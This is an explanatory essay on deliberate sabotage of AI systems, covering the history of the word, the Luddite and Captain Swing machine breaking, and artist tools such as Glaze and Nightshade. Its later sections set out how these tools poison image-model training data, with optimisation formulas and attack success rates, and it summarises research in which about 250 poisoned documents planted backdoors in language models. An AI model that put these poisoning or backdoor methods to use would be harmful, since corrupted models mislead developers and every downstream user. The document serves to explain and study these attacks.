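# Deliberate sabotage of AI systems by workers and communities who oppose them

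## What counts as sabotage of an AI system

Sabotage of an AI system is a deliberate act meant to make the system perform worse, cost more or stop. Spies and extortionists might do this, but so do people who simply object to the system. They include artists who do not want a model to copy their style, website owners who resent the programs that copy their pages, drivers and office staff who oppose their employers' software, and crowds who set fire to driverless taxis.

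One of the gentlest examples is *Musa Victoriosa*, a painting by the San Francisco concept artist Karla Ortiz. According to ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*, Ortiz ran the online copy through Glaze, a University of Chicago program that masks an artist's style. The US broadcaster VOA reported that it was the first work to be treated this way. Glaze makes small changes that people can barely see but that mislead a model. In an example from University of Chicago Magazine, a person sees a watercolour portrait where the model may register Cubist blocks of colour. If someone trains a model on enough such pictures to imitate the artist, it produces images in a different style. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* quotes an earlier request from Ortiz for a blunter tool, one that would produce bananas whenever someone typed her name into an image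 generator.

Ortiz's alteration of her own picture meets the definition of sabotage because she acted deliberately, objected to the system, and wanted its copies of her work to come out wrong. She broke into nothing, and the makers of Glaze call it protection. But a lock on a studio door only keeps a burglar out, while the altered picture goes into the training data with all the others and spoils what the model learns. An act can meet the definition and still be lawful, or even admirable.

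### How a model learns, and where someone can interfere

A modern AI model learns its behaviour from examples, such as images, text or records, rather than from a list of rules written by programmers. These examples are called training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that the examples pass through layers of connected units, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights. The first long round of training, called pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

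Most of those examples come from the web, where a program called a crawler visits pages and copies them. For an image generator, the crawler gathers pictures and their captions. According to Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, one widely used collection, LAION, holds 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, and its collectors threw out little beyond pictures with very short or mismatched captions. A website owner can post a notice telling crawlers to stay away, but Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) complain in *Nightshade* that nobody can enforce such a notice or check that a developer obeyed it. This partly explains why people who had posted notices moved on to other methods.

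The next stage is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. When Shan and colleagues tested Glaze, they found that copying one artist's style takes as few as 20 of the artist's pictures and under 20 minutes on a low-end home graphics card. One altered picture is a negligible share of a training set of 5 billion, but it is 5% of a fine-tuning set of 20. If an artist alters all her new work, her altered pictures may make up most of the fine-tuning set.

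One way to sabotage an AI system is to alter its training data, which anyone with a web page can do. But the altered material has no effect until somebody trains a model on it, and the person who altered it may never find out whether anyone did.

An opponent can also tamper with a system's inputs after training, such as the road sign in front of a car's camera or the text typed into a chatbot. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls it evasion when someone alters an input so that a trained model makes an error, and data poisoning when someone inserts or modifies training examples. A misleading input takes effect immediately, but the effect usually lasts only as long as the input does.

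An opponent can also attack physical equipment, such as chips, cables, buildings and cars, without knowing how models learn. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that AI runs on to ordinary cybersecurity. That makes sense for a guide to machine learning, but it would be strange to omit them from an account of sabotage.

Inputs to a deployed AI system can later become training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers gather feedback from users and often fine-tune the system again after deployment. A false rating that an annoyed employee enters today can therefore become a training example next month.

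### The word, and the shoes

The word "sabotage" almost certainly does not come from French workers throwing their wooden shoes, or *sabots*, into machines, as a popular story claims. Grammarphobia (2010), a language blog, reports that there is no evidence of anyone throwing a sabot into machinery. *Iowa Farmers, Wooden Shoes and French Silk Weavers* (2017), a history of the word based on period newspapers and books, finds the story in a 1903 American textbook, which attributed the shoe-throwing to silk weavers in Lyon. Brief American press reports of the weavers' 1894 strike mention neither shoes nor broken looms.

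The better-supported origin of the word "sabotage" is French slang for clumsy work. Country people walked heavily in their wooden shoes, or sabots, and bad work was said to be done as if with blows of a sabot. Émile Pouget, an anarchist active in the French unions, took this slang to a national union congress at Toulouse in 1897. He wanted a French name for "go canny", the British tactic of working slowly on purpose. His pamphlet *Sabotage*, published in English in 1912, gives the formula as bad work for bad wages.

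Workers sabotaged machines long before the practice was called sabotage. The Luddites, for example, were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.

Two decades after Toulouse, just after the First World War, the American economist Thorstein Veblen complained in *The Engineers and the Price System* that hostile newspapers had taught Americans to take "sabotage" to mean arson and explosives. He preferred to define it as "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", a phrase from the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical American union. Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, one of the union's organisers, had used nearly the same words in the subtitle of her 1917 pamphlet, *Sabotage*.

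Veblen was right that the word had acquired a bad name, and not only among employers. In 1912 the Socialist Party of America adopted a rule against members who advocated "crime, sabotage or other methods of violence", according to the publishers' note to the English edition of Pouget. But Veblen's history of the word is too gentle. The first union programme that used it included both slow work and broken equipment. The report that won over the Toulouse congress recommended spoiling the goods and, where the employer owned the machines, sabotaging those too. Pouget admired a railway union leader who had boasted that two cents' worth of a certain ingredient could put a locomotive out of action.

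Veblen also stretched the term to cover any strike, any lockout, and any company's decision to limit production to keep prices up. He was making a serious point, that businesses routinely obstruct production and nobody calls them criminals. But his usage is too broad for sorting disputes over AI, because it gives the same name to a writer who stops work and a man who burns a car.

### What falls outside

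An illustrator who will not use an image generator is not sabotaging it, and neither is one who takes her portfolio offline so that crawlers cannot copy it. Shan and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 people for the Glaze project, nearly all of them artists. More than 95% of the artists posted work online, and 53% of those expected to cut back or remove it if they had not already. If enough of them did, image models would have less to learn from. That would still be refusal, even though some of the artists would welcome the effect, because the pictures that remained would be what they appear to be. The illustrator commits sabotage if she instead leaves a picture online and changes it so that a model learns something false.

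Workers who stay in their paid jobs and do them badly on purpose are committing sabotage, even if they want the same things as strikers, who stop work openly. The Writers Guild of America struck in 2023, partly to demand limits on generative AI, but the strike didn't make any software work worse. Pouget describes a case of sabotage among Glasgow dockers, who lost a strike for higher pay in 1889 and had to return at the old rate. During the strike, the contractors had hired farm hands, who dropped cargo into the sea, and had said they were satisfied with the results. The union secretary therefore told the dockers to work exactly as the farm hands had, and within days the contractors offered the raise. Pouget was a propagandist for the tactic and his story is suspiciously neat, but it illustrates the difference between sabotage and a strike. An employee who deliberately feeds her company's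 AI tool bad examples is doing what the dockers did.

Lawful protest differs from sabotage partly in its intended audience. In November 2022, artists angry at ArtStation, a site where professionals show their portfolios, flooded it with anti-AI images for several weeks, until the site banned them. This was protest because the images were addressed to the site's operators and users. But developers also collected training pictures from ArtStation, so some of the slogans could have ended up in a model, and some participants may well have hoped they would. Posting the same images for that purpose would have been sabotage.

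Sabotage is hardest to distinguish from cheating for private gain. After soldiers put down a revolt in Lyon in 1831, the city's silk spinners began to oil their fingers. Merchants weighed the silk they gave out and the thread they got back, but the oil added weight, so a spinner could return less silk and the weights would still match exactly. The oil also stained the thread. This looks like fraud, but Pouget, following the novelist Balzac, called it a reprisal against manufacturers who had answered hunger with bayonets. Quite possibly it was both. A driver who tricks dispatch software into offering a better fare is similarly hard to classify. His act is cheating if he only wants the money, but it is sabotage to the extent that he also means to defeat the software that manages him.

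Crime for profit is easier to set apart. Someone who corrupts a company's model and then sells the company a fix needs that company to stay in business. Violence against people is a separate wrong because a person is not a system, though both can happen in one event. Someone who burns a car with a passenger inside has sabotaged the car and attacked the passenger. Damage to an adversary's property does not always count as sabotage either. A note to the English edition of Pouget excludes damage to an employer's signs, on the grounds that the same reasoning would make breaking the boss's gold watch sabotage.

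### Four questions to ask of each case

Sabotage of an AI system can target its training data, its inputs or its equipment. The target largely determines who can carry out the sabotage, how soon it works and whether anyone can undo it.

Actors differ in what they want. Some want to withhold something, as Ortiz did when she showed the painting and kept back the style. Others want to degrade the system, destroy it, or bargain. Even people who use the same tool can have different aims. Nightshade, a companion program to Glaze, corrupts what a model learns about ordinary subjects. Shawn Shan, who led the project, told VOA that the goal was to persuade developers to pay for the art they use, while Ortiz spoke of damaging their future products. The difference matters to developers because licence fees can satisfy someone who is bargaining but not someone who wants the product gone.

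Sabotage is often partly open and partly hidden. In another of Pouget's stories, the night telegraph operators of Paris petitioned for double overtime pay around 1881 and got no reply. The city's lines then went dead for four or five days. Engineers searched the whole central office and found nothing. The administration granted the raise, and the next day the lines worked. The operators hid how they had done it and who was responsible, but they could not have won the raise if nobody had known their grievance. People who alter training data have a further reason to hide what they have done, because a developer who can recognise the altered pictures can discard them.

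Sabotage may harm the company or the saboteur, who can lose a job or go to prison. It may also harm third parties, meaning people who neither run the system nor took part in the act. In Paris, the third parties were everybody waiting for a telegram. Nightshade, according to its makers, changes a poisoned model's behaviour for all its users, including those who never copied an artist's work. An act that is easy to defend when it harms only the company becomes much harder to defend when it harms third parties.

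### Two risks

Loss of training data integrity means that a developer can no longer trust the data a model learned from. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American and allied agencies, explains that models take their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. The damage can also spread to other models, since developers build new models on top of old ones.

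*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which about 250 poisoned documents compromised language models of different sizes to a similar degree. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were trained on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training set, which for a large model would be more than an attacker could realistically supply.

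One determined person could put 250 pages online, but that does not mean one person could ruin a commercial model. The researchers controlled the training set, whereas a protester's pages would have to be picked up by the crawler and get past the developer's filters. The researchers also planted a backdoor, a hidden flaw that shows itself only when a particular trigger appears, and making a model worse at everything is harder. However, developers can lose trust in their data before any attack succeeds. A developer who merely suspects poisoning has to pay for checking or buy data from a safer source.

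Loss of deployment safety means that a system in use endangers people because someone interfered with it. NIST lists cases in which small alterations to images made vehicle software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, or sent a self-driving car into the oncoming lane. These cases come from security research rather than protest, but they show how misleading inputs can make software-controlled vehicles dangerous.

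Poisoned training data can lead to this second danger if the model is used in a car or a hospital. But the two risks are often largely unrelated. Ortiz's painting might spoil a forger's model without hurting anyone. A crowd that surrounds a driverless taxi endangers people in or next to the car but does nothing to its training data.

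## Machine breaking in England, 1811 to 1830

Machine breaking is the destruction of machinery by workers to protest or to put pressure on an employer. English workers did it on and off from the late seventeenth century until about 1830. The best known, the Luddites, attacked textile machinery in the Midlands, Yorkshire and Lancashire, mainly in 1811 and 1812. They claimed to follow a "General Ludd", named after Ned Lud, who supposedly smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779 but may never have existed. Many Luddites earned their living on machines and were selective about which ones they broke, though people now use "Luddite" for anyone who dislikes new technology.

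### Knitters, croppers and weavers

The Nottinghamshire Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings on knitting machines called frames. Frames had been in use for two centuries, and many knitters rented theirs from hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work. The historian Carl Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, lists their complaints: low piece rates, the hiring of people who had not served an apprenticeship, payment in goods instead of cash, and "cut-ups", cheap goods that hosiers made on extra-large frames.

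In February and early March 1811, knitters broke into workshops at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed wires from the frames and left the wires in local churches. The hosiers could have them back if they changed their practices. They did not, and on 11 March a crowd of knitters gathered in Nottingham market place to complain. Magistrates dispersed them, and that night some of them met again at Arnold and destroyed about 60 frames.

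The attacks resumed in the autumn, after several hosiers had received threatening letters. The main target was the wide frame, which let hosiers replace men with women at lower pay. On 10 November a group attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. One attacker died of a gunshot wound, but the others got in and destroyed the furniture and every wide frame, leaving the standard frames untouched. As the attacks spread, knitters also began to break standard frames if the people working them were women or had accepted lower pay.

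Yorkshire's croppers objected more directly to the machine itself. They finished woollen cloth by shearing its raised surface by hand, and the shearing frame did the same job mechanically. Their attacks began near Huddersfield on 22 February 1812 and soon reached Leeds. Within a fortnight, the croppers had destroyed, or the owners had disabled, most of the frames there outside the largest mills. On 9 April about 300 men wrecked the frames, shears, cloth and windows of a mill at Horbury. A few nights later soldiers and the owner, William Cartwright, beat off an attack on Rawfolds mill, and two Luddites died. Some croppers then decided to kill the mill owners. They failed to kill Cartwright but killed another owner, William Horsfall.

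Workers in Lancashire and Cheshire hated the power loom, which competed with hand weavers. Machine breaking was less common here and is hard to separate from food riots and radical politics. On 13 April 1812 Stockport spinners, carters and coal miners rioted over food at Macclesfield. The next day the same crowd attacked a steam-powered factory at Edgley and broke its looms. Lancashire crowds had been more selective in 1778–80. According to the historian Eric Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), they spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

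### Petitions, letters and a royal charter

Most of these workers had tried the law first. The knitters had petitioned Parliament in the 1770s to regulate their wages and the use of apprentices. When that failed, they destroyed some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a businessman who had given evidence against them. Woollen workers campaigned to keep the old apprenticeship rules, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. Griffin mentions a later petition, said to have 130,000 signatures, that also got no meaningful help from the government.

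Kevin Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, adds that the Nottinghamshire knitters believed the law was already on their side. In 1663 Charles II had granted their trade a charter with powers to inspect work, license apprentices and prosecute people who sold substandard goods. The knitters' company had won a case under it as recently as 1808. In a declaration dated 1 January 1812, the knitters claimed that the charter overrode the Act of Parliament that made frame breaking a felony. The claim was legally hopeless, but it shows that they thought of themselves as enforcing rules, and they wrote in legal terms such as jurisdiction, damages and forfeiture.

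Unlike the knitters, the croppers had no charter, only a single statute against a cloth-finishing machine called the gig mill, and Parliament had repealed it. A leaflet that circulated in Yorkshire early in 1812 called on the public to take up arms and bring down "all Nobles and Tyrants". Binfield suspects that the knitters' charter helped keep them moderate, though he admits this would be difficult to prove.

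### Troops, the gallows and Lord Byron

By Hobsbawm's figure, the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, far more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. In Nottinghamshire, the soldiers mostly arrived too late.

Parliament then passed *The Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812, which raised the maximum penalty from fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony to death. A person could be hanged for breaking a stocking or lace frame, for cutting the stockings on it, or even for entering a house by force with intent to do either. Anyone who had someone else's frame at home and found it broken had to tell the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48, evidently because ministers suspected that the knitters who rented the frames were helping the frame breakers.

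Lord Byron, the poet, used his first speech in the House of Lords to oppose the bill. According to Hansard (*HL Deb 27 February 1812*), he said that 40 frames had been broken the evening before he left Nottinghamshire, and that only "absolute want" could have driven once honest people to break them. He blamed the long war with France more than the machines. He said that convicting a starving man under such a law would require "Twelve Butchers for a Jury" and a judge like Jeffreys, notorious for mass hangings in 1685.

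Other peers made a better practical case against the bill than Byron did in his famous speech. Lord Liverpool opened the debate for the government, arguing that the terror of a death sentence would work where lighter punishments had not. Lord Holland pointed out that the real difficulty was catching anyone, and that witnesses would be even less willing to talk if the penalty was death. Lord Grenville said that nobody had used the existing law in the 20 years since it was passed, so ministers could not know that it had failed. The bill's opponents were not defending Luddite economics. Lord Lauderdale, who was one of them, agreed with the Lord Chancellor that improved machinery benefited the workers. The opponents lost a motion to adjourn by 32 votes to 17.

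The hangings took place in Yorkshire, where the new Act played no part. It protected the hosiery and lace trades and did not mention shearing frames, so prosecutors there relied on other crimes. *8th January 1813* (2013), a post on the blog Luddite Bicentenary, reports that the authorities hanged George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith on 8 January 1813 for the murder of Horsfall. Four days later the judge sentenced 15 more men to death and called their belief that machinery harmed workers "a strange delusion". According to his speech, in the blog's *12th January 1813* (2013), only five of the 15 had attacked Rawfolds mill. The other ten had committed robbery or burglary, some of it in search of weapons. One of those ten was transported for life instead, and the remaining 14 men were hanged on 16 January. Six others were sentenced to seven years' transportation over secret oaths.

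Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame breaking with transportation in December 1813, then restored the death penalty in 1817. This suggests the government was not sure that its deterrent had worked.

### Bargaining by riot

Historians long treated machine breaking as a blind and pointless reaction to progress. Hobsbawm's 1952 essay changed the debate by arguing that, in most cases, workers broke machines to win better terms from an employer and had no special hostility to the machines. He called this "collective bargaining by riot". Unions hardly existed in many of these trades, and Parliament had banned them in 1799 and 1800.

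Hobsbawm's case rests on how the work was organised. Knitters lived scattered across dozens of villages, had no strike funds, and could not easily stop a neighbour from taking the work they refused. Breaking the frames guaranteed a stoppage. He quotes the town clerk of Nottingham, who explained in 1814 that the knitters were striking against one firm because most of its workers owned their frames and could withdraw them. Most other firms owned the frames and rented them out, so the clerk thought that breaking them was probably the most effective way to coerce those firms. The same logic applied to coal miners, who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise, though they are not thought to have objected to the machinery itself.

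Hobsbawm accepted that some workers hated labour-saving machines, but he thought resistance to them was weaker than is popularly believed and extended well beyond workers. Many small masters disliked the new machines for helping their bigger competitors. He wrote that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite.

Later historians have kept Hobsbawm's main argument but qualified parts of it. He went too far in saying that the Midlands attacks were not directed against new machinery at all, since the spread of wide frames helped set off the attacks of November 1811. His account also fits the croppers poorly, because no wage offer would have settled their dispute over the shearing frame. The Wiltshire cloth workers who burned mills in 1802 had an early union, so riot was not always a substitute for one. However, Griffin accepts Matthew Roberts's finding that neither unions nor appeals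 to the law were central in the Nottinghamshire villages.

E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), thought Luddism was about more than pay. He saw it as the moment when the state dropped its old duty to protect the trades and imposed free-market economics on people who had never agreed to it. The petitions and the charter support him. But Binfield, who went on to edit the Luddites' letters, songs and proclamations, suggests that scholars such as Thompson concentrated on the threatening letters more than the legalistic ones. Starting with the death threats makes the Luddites look like revolutionaries, although their declarations about apprentices and forfeiture read more like the work of an angry trade association.

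### Captain Swing

The largest wave of machine breaking came from farm workers. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, was their main winter job and supplied up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. On 24 August 1830 a gang of about two dozen men destroyed one at Wingmore in Kent. The magistrates gave the first offenders four days in gaol, which workers elsewhere took as a vindication, and by late November there were riots across southern England. Threatening letters were signed "Swing", so people called the unrest the Captain Swing riots, although no such captain existed. The rioters also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief.

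Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. No census of the machines exists, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 and found 549 advertisements that placed a machine in a particular parish. They added machines from official farming surveys and compared the result with a database of more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on officials as well as machine breaking. Across the 9,674 parishes in their data, the probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

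That gap could understate the effect of machines on rioting, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying them, or overstate it, because something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a cause of machine adoption that had no other connection with rioting, which economists call an instrument, and chose soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and in Britain wheat did badly on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, soil type had made no clear difference to unrest.

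By this method, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger number is hard to take literally, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably so high because the newspapers missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement. If the newspapers advertised only one machine in nine everywhere, the effect per actual machine would be about 0.7 riots, which is still large.

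Part of the link between threshing machines and unrest is automatic, because crowds could only break machines in parishes that had them, though attacks on threshing machines (514 in the second half of 1830) were a minority of the incidents. Wheat parishes may also have been more exposed to that year's poor harvest for reasons unrelated to machinery. Even so, this is much better evidence than the letters and trial reports historians had before.

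Threshing machines alone were not enough to cause riots. Farmers in West Sussex had used them for nearly 40 years before anyone there rioted over them. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes close to a manufacturing town, where labourers could find other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to keep a cow. Voth told the American Economic Association that the unrest was like a wildfire, in that someone will always start one and the question is why conditions allowed it to spread.

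### What the machine breakers got

Machine breakers won wage rises, but these rarely lasted. Two weeks after the first night of frame breaking at Arnold, a public meeting in Nottingham condemned the attacks and resolved to restore piece rates to their earlier level. Later agreements there collapsed because some employers ignored them. In 1830 frightened farmers and parishes raised wages and poor relief across the south, but many cut them again once the troops arrived. By 4 December, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its promise.

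Hobsbawm argues that this is the wrong test, because workers without scarce skills were always on the defensive and did well just to keep wages from falling. The threat of machine breaking could achieve that even if no one carried it out. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think mine owners in the north-east could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines.

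The evidence that machine breaking delayed the adoption of machines is stronger than commonly assumed. After riots in 1776 and 1781, the spinning jenny was not widely used in Somerset until the late 1780s. After the attacks of 1802, most Wiltshire clothiers put off gig mills and shearing frames for several years. Farm labourers were the least organised group but had the most success. In many districts threshing machines did not come back into general use until about 1840. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas, but that result is not in the published article. Hobsbawm cautions that many farmers had never much liked the machines, and some left them out in the open for the crowd to break, so nobody can tell how much of the delay the rioters caused.

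Machine breaking did not stop mechanisation in the long run. The factories of Yorkshire and Lancashire kept mechanising, and repression ended organised machine breaking in the cloth trades. The punishments were severe. For the Swing riots alone, the courts had 19 people executed and 505 transported. The riots may have had a political effect, since Caprettini and Voth cite research linking them to the electoral reform of 1832, but the people who broke threshing machines at Wingmore were not trying to bring about that reform.

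### The Luddites' modern defenders

In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), the American technology journalist Brian Merchant presents the Luddites' revolt as the start of a rebellion against big technology companies that today's gig workers are continuing. Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, argues in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) that the Luddites were right, and that the left should learn from workers who resist new machinery instead of waiting for technology to free them. Both argue that the Luddites opposed particular uses of machines and did not fear technology itself, and most historians agree.

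The comparison is weaker when it treats the Luddites as a single movement with a general theory of technology. According to the Publishers Weekly review of Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield wanted to rescue them both from Marxists, who saw them as pioneers of class consciousness, and from "latter-day technophobes". Knitters, croppers and weavers had different grievances, and Griffin warns that universal concepts obscure such local differences. Modern admirers would not want to revive all of the knitters' programme. The knitters were defending the privileges of a chartered trade against outsiders, and some of them smashed frames because women were working them.

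Opponents of AI would also find it hard to gain the leverage the Luddites had. The Luddites lived among neighbours who would not inform on them, and the machines they broke were expensive, local and slow to replace. A hosier who lost 60 frames in a night had to replace them, whereas a company with a damaged AI model can usually restore an earlier copy.

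## Artists who alter their images: Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from the University of Chicago, change a picture slightly so that an AI model learns the wrong thing from it. Artists use Glaze to stop others from copying their style by fine-tuning a model on their work. Nightshade aims to corrupt a developer's base model for everyone who uses it. Ben Zhao, the professor whose team built both programs, told the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, that Glaze is a defence and Nightshade an "offensive deterrent".

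By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. One person can download several versions, so this figure doesn't measure how many artists use the programs, nor does it measure how many altered pictures are online.

### Why artists wanted them

In 2022 hobbyists became able to copy a living artist's style at home. A Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and shared it for free. People could imitate the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski without fine-tuning, just by typing his name into a prompt, because so many pictures in the training data carried it. Shan and colleagues opened their conference talk on Glaze with the example of the painter Kelly McKernan, who lived on commissions and prints. The LAION collection held more than 50 of McKernan's paintings, without McKernan's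 consent or any payment.

In Shan and colleagues' survey for the Glaze project, 77% of the artists thought a model had copied the sample styles successfully or very successfully, and 24% said AI art had already affected their job security. The sample probably overrepresents worried artists, since professional groups that were already campaigning distributed the survey. The researchers were surprised by how many respondents objected to the use of pictures without permission or payment, and not only to the existence of AI art. One wrote that with both permission and payment, "I would have no problem."

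Glaze offered artists a way to keep posting their work when the alternatives were poor. Lawsuits take years, and taking work offline hides it from customers as well as crawlers. Of the artists who expected to post less, 55% thought doing so would significantly affect their careers.

### How Glaze works

An image model learns from a picture's features, a list of numbers that capture its objects, positions, colours and style. A component called a feature extractor computes these numbers from the pixels. During training, the developer adjusts the model until it can predict a picture's features from its caption. To make a new picture, the model predicts features from the user's prompt, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Glaze and Nightshade both exploit the fact that two pictures can look the same to a person but have quite different features.

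Glaze first chooses a target style. It measures how much the features of the artist's work differ from those of many other artists' work, and picks at random from the artists whose work is moderately different. Disguising an Impressionist's work as Fauvist would protect the artist very little, because most people can't tell the two styles apart.

A style-transfer model then repaints her picture in the chosen style, keeping the subject and composition. Glaze uses this copy only as a target and doesn't show it to anyone.

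Finally, Glaze searches for a small change to the original that makes its features resemble those of the repainted copy. In the paper's notation, it solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))) over δ, subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the original picture and δ is the change, which the team calls a cloak. Φ is the feature extractor, T is the target style, and Ω(x, T) is the picture repainted in that style. Dist is the distance between two sets of features, |δ| is how visible the change is to a person, and p is the most visibility the artist will accept. In practice the program folds the limit into a single quantity and makes that as small as it can:

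‖Φ(Ω(x, T)) − Φ(x + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the squared distance between the features. The second term uses LPIPS, a standard measure of how different two pictures look to people. It is zero while the change stays within the limit and grows once the change exceeds it. The number α sets how heavily the second term counts. The program adjusts the picture in hundreds of small steps, each in the direction that lowers the total. This takes about a minute on a good graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

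Glaze uses a repainted copy of the artwork to direct its changes at style. Earlier cloaks, which people used to hide their faces from recognition software, altered all of a picture's features at once. When the Glaze team tried two of them on artwork, the cloaks failed even with visible changes, because most of the permitted change went into shapes and positions. The repainted copy has the same shapes and positions as the original, so moving the image toward it changes almost only the style. Even a partial shift is enough, because a model that has learned a style halfway between realism and Van Gogh will put thick oil brushstrokes into a realist portrait, which nobody would accept as the artist's work.

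To test Glaze, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, on work by historical painters and four living artists, who supplied unpublished pictures. Other artists then compared the imitations with the originals. For the living artists, under 5% of raters considered the style protected when the pictures were uncloaked, and 94% did when they were cloaked. When an artist had cloaked only a quarter of her pictures, 87% still rated the protection a success. The results are impressive, but the raters wanted Glaze to work (over 88% of the artists surveyed hoped to use it), and the team chose the fine-tuning procedure.

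Glaze also has limits. Its University of Chicago developers warn on their website that the changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, which are common in cartoons. They also say that Glaze works poorly or not at all for styles a base model can already reproduce, such as Van Gogh's, although the original paper reported 93% success for historical painters. After OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image model in March 2025, users could generate pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli on request. Cloaking new drawings cannot remove what such a model has already learned from old ones. OpenAI's decision to block some requests for living artists' styles helped those artists a little.

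### Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Other groups built protections on the same principle. Mist pushes a picture's features towards a fixed black-and-white pattern instead of another artist's style, so it doesn't need a copy repainted in that style. *StyleGuard* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises Mist for leaving noticeable, unnatural textures.

Anti-DreamBooth interferes with a different part of the model. Its authors wanted to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person, though it also works against style mimicry. Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models, which learn by adding random noise to a picture's features and then guessing what the noise was. Tang, Krinsky and Bharati (2025), in *StyleProtect*, give the error that training tries to reduce as the average of

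‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise added, ε̂ is the model's guess, zₜ is the noisy version of the features at step t, and c is the caption. Anti-DreamBooth looks for a small change to the picture that makes this error as large as possible. Because the model changes as it trains, the program alternates between training a copy of the model and updating the picture.

### Nightshade and concept sparsity

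The Chicago team designed Glaze for small fine-tuning sets in which most of the pictures are cloaked. A base model is a much harder target because it trains on hundreds of millions of pictures. Attacks on simpler image classifiers typically had to poison 5% to 20% of the training data, and even 1% of a large image collection is millions of pictures.

Shan and colleagues realised that to ruin a model's images of dogs, an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs in the training data, not the whole collection. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, and found that over 92% of concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Dogs appeared in about 0.1% and aliens in under 0.01%. Even when closely related words were included, over 92% of concepts each had less than 0.2%. The team calls this scarcity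 of images per concept "concept sparsity".

The crude way to exploit concept sparsity is to post pictures with false captions, such as cats captioned as dogs. In the team's tests, 500 to 1,000 of these mismatched pairs were enough to corrupt a concept, but software that checks captions against pictures caught 89% of them. False captions could also distort search results and mislead blind people who use software that reads picture descriptions aloud.

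Nightshade keeps the caption true and hides the cat in the features. To turn "dog" into "cat", it first selects captions that are strongly about dogs, together with the real photographs that belong to them. It then asks an open image model for "a photo of a cat", which produces a very typical cat, called an anchor image. Finally it alters each dog photograph by solving nearly the same problem as Glaze:

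minimise D(F(x + δ), F(xᵃ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ < p

Here x is the dog photograph, xᵃ is the anchor image of the cat, δ is the change to the photograph, F is the feature extractor, D is the distance between features, ‖δ‖ is how visible the change is, and p is the limit on that visibility. A person still sees a dog with a caption about a dog, but a model trained on the photograph learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

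A few such pictures can do a lot of damage because ordinary training data is so varied. Real dog photographs show different breeds, poses, backgrounds and lighting, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. Nightshade's pictures all push the model towards the same typical cat. When the team used Glaze's method instead, they needed 800 pictures, about as many as the crude attack.

### What Nightshade did in the laboratory

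The team tested Nightshade on four image models, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the newest in its series. With 100 poisoned pictures of a concept, SDXL got that concept wrong 85% of the time, and with 200 the rate rose to 96%. Many of the pictures counted as correct were also unusable, such as one of a dog with six legs. The attack was less effective but still worked when the team prepared the poison with a different model from the one it was attacking. With 200 pictures, the success rate in these cases ranged from 72% to 90%. Artists would nearly always be in this position, because they cannot know which model a developer will train.

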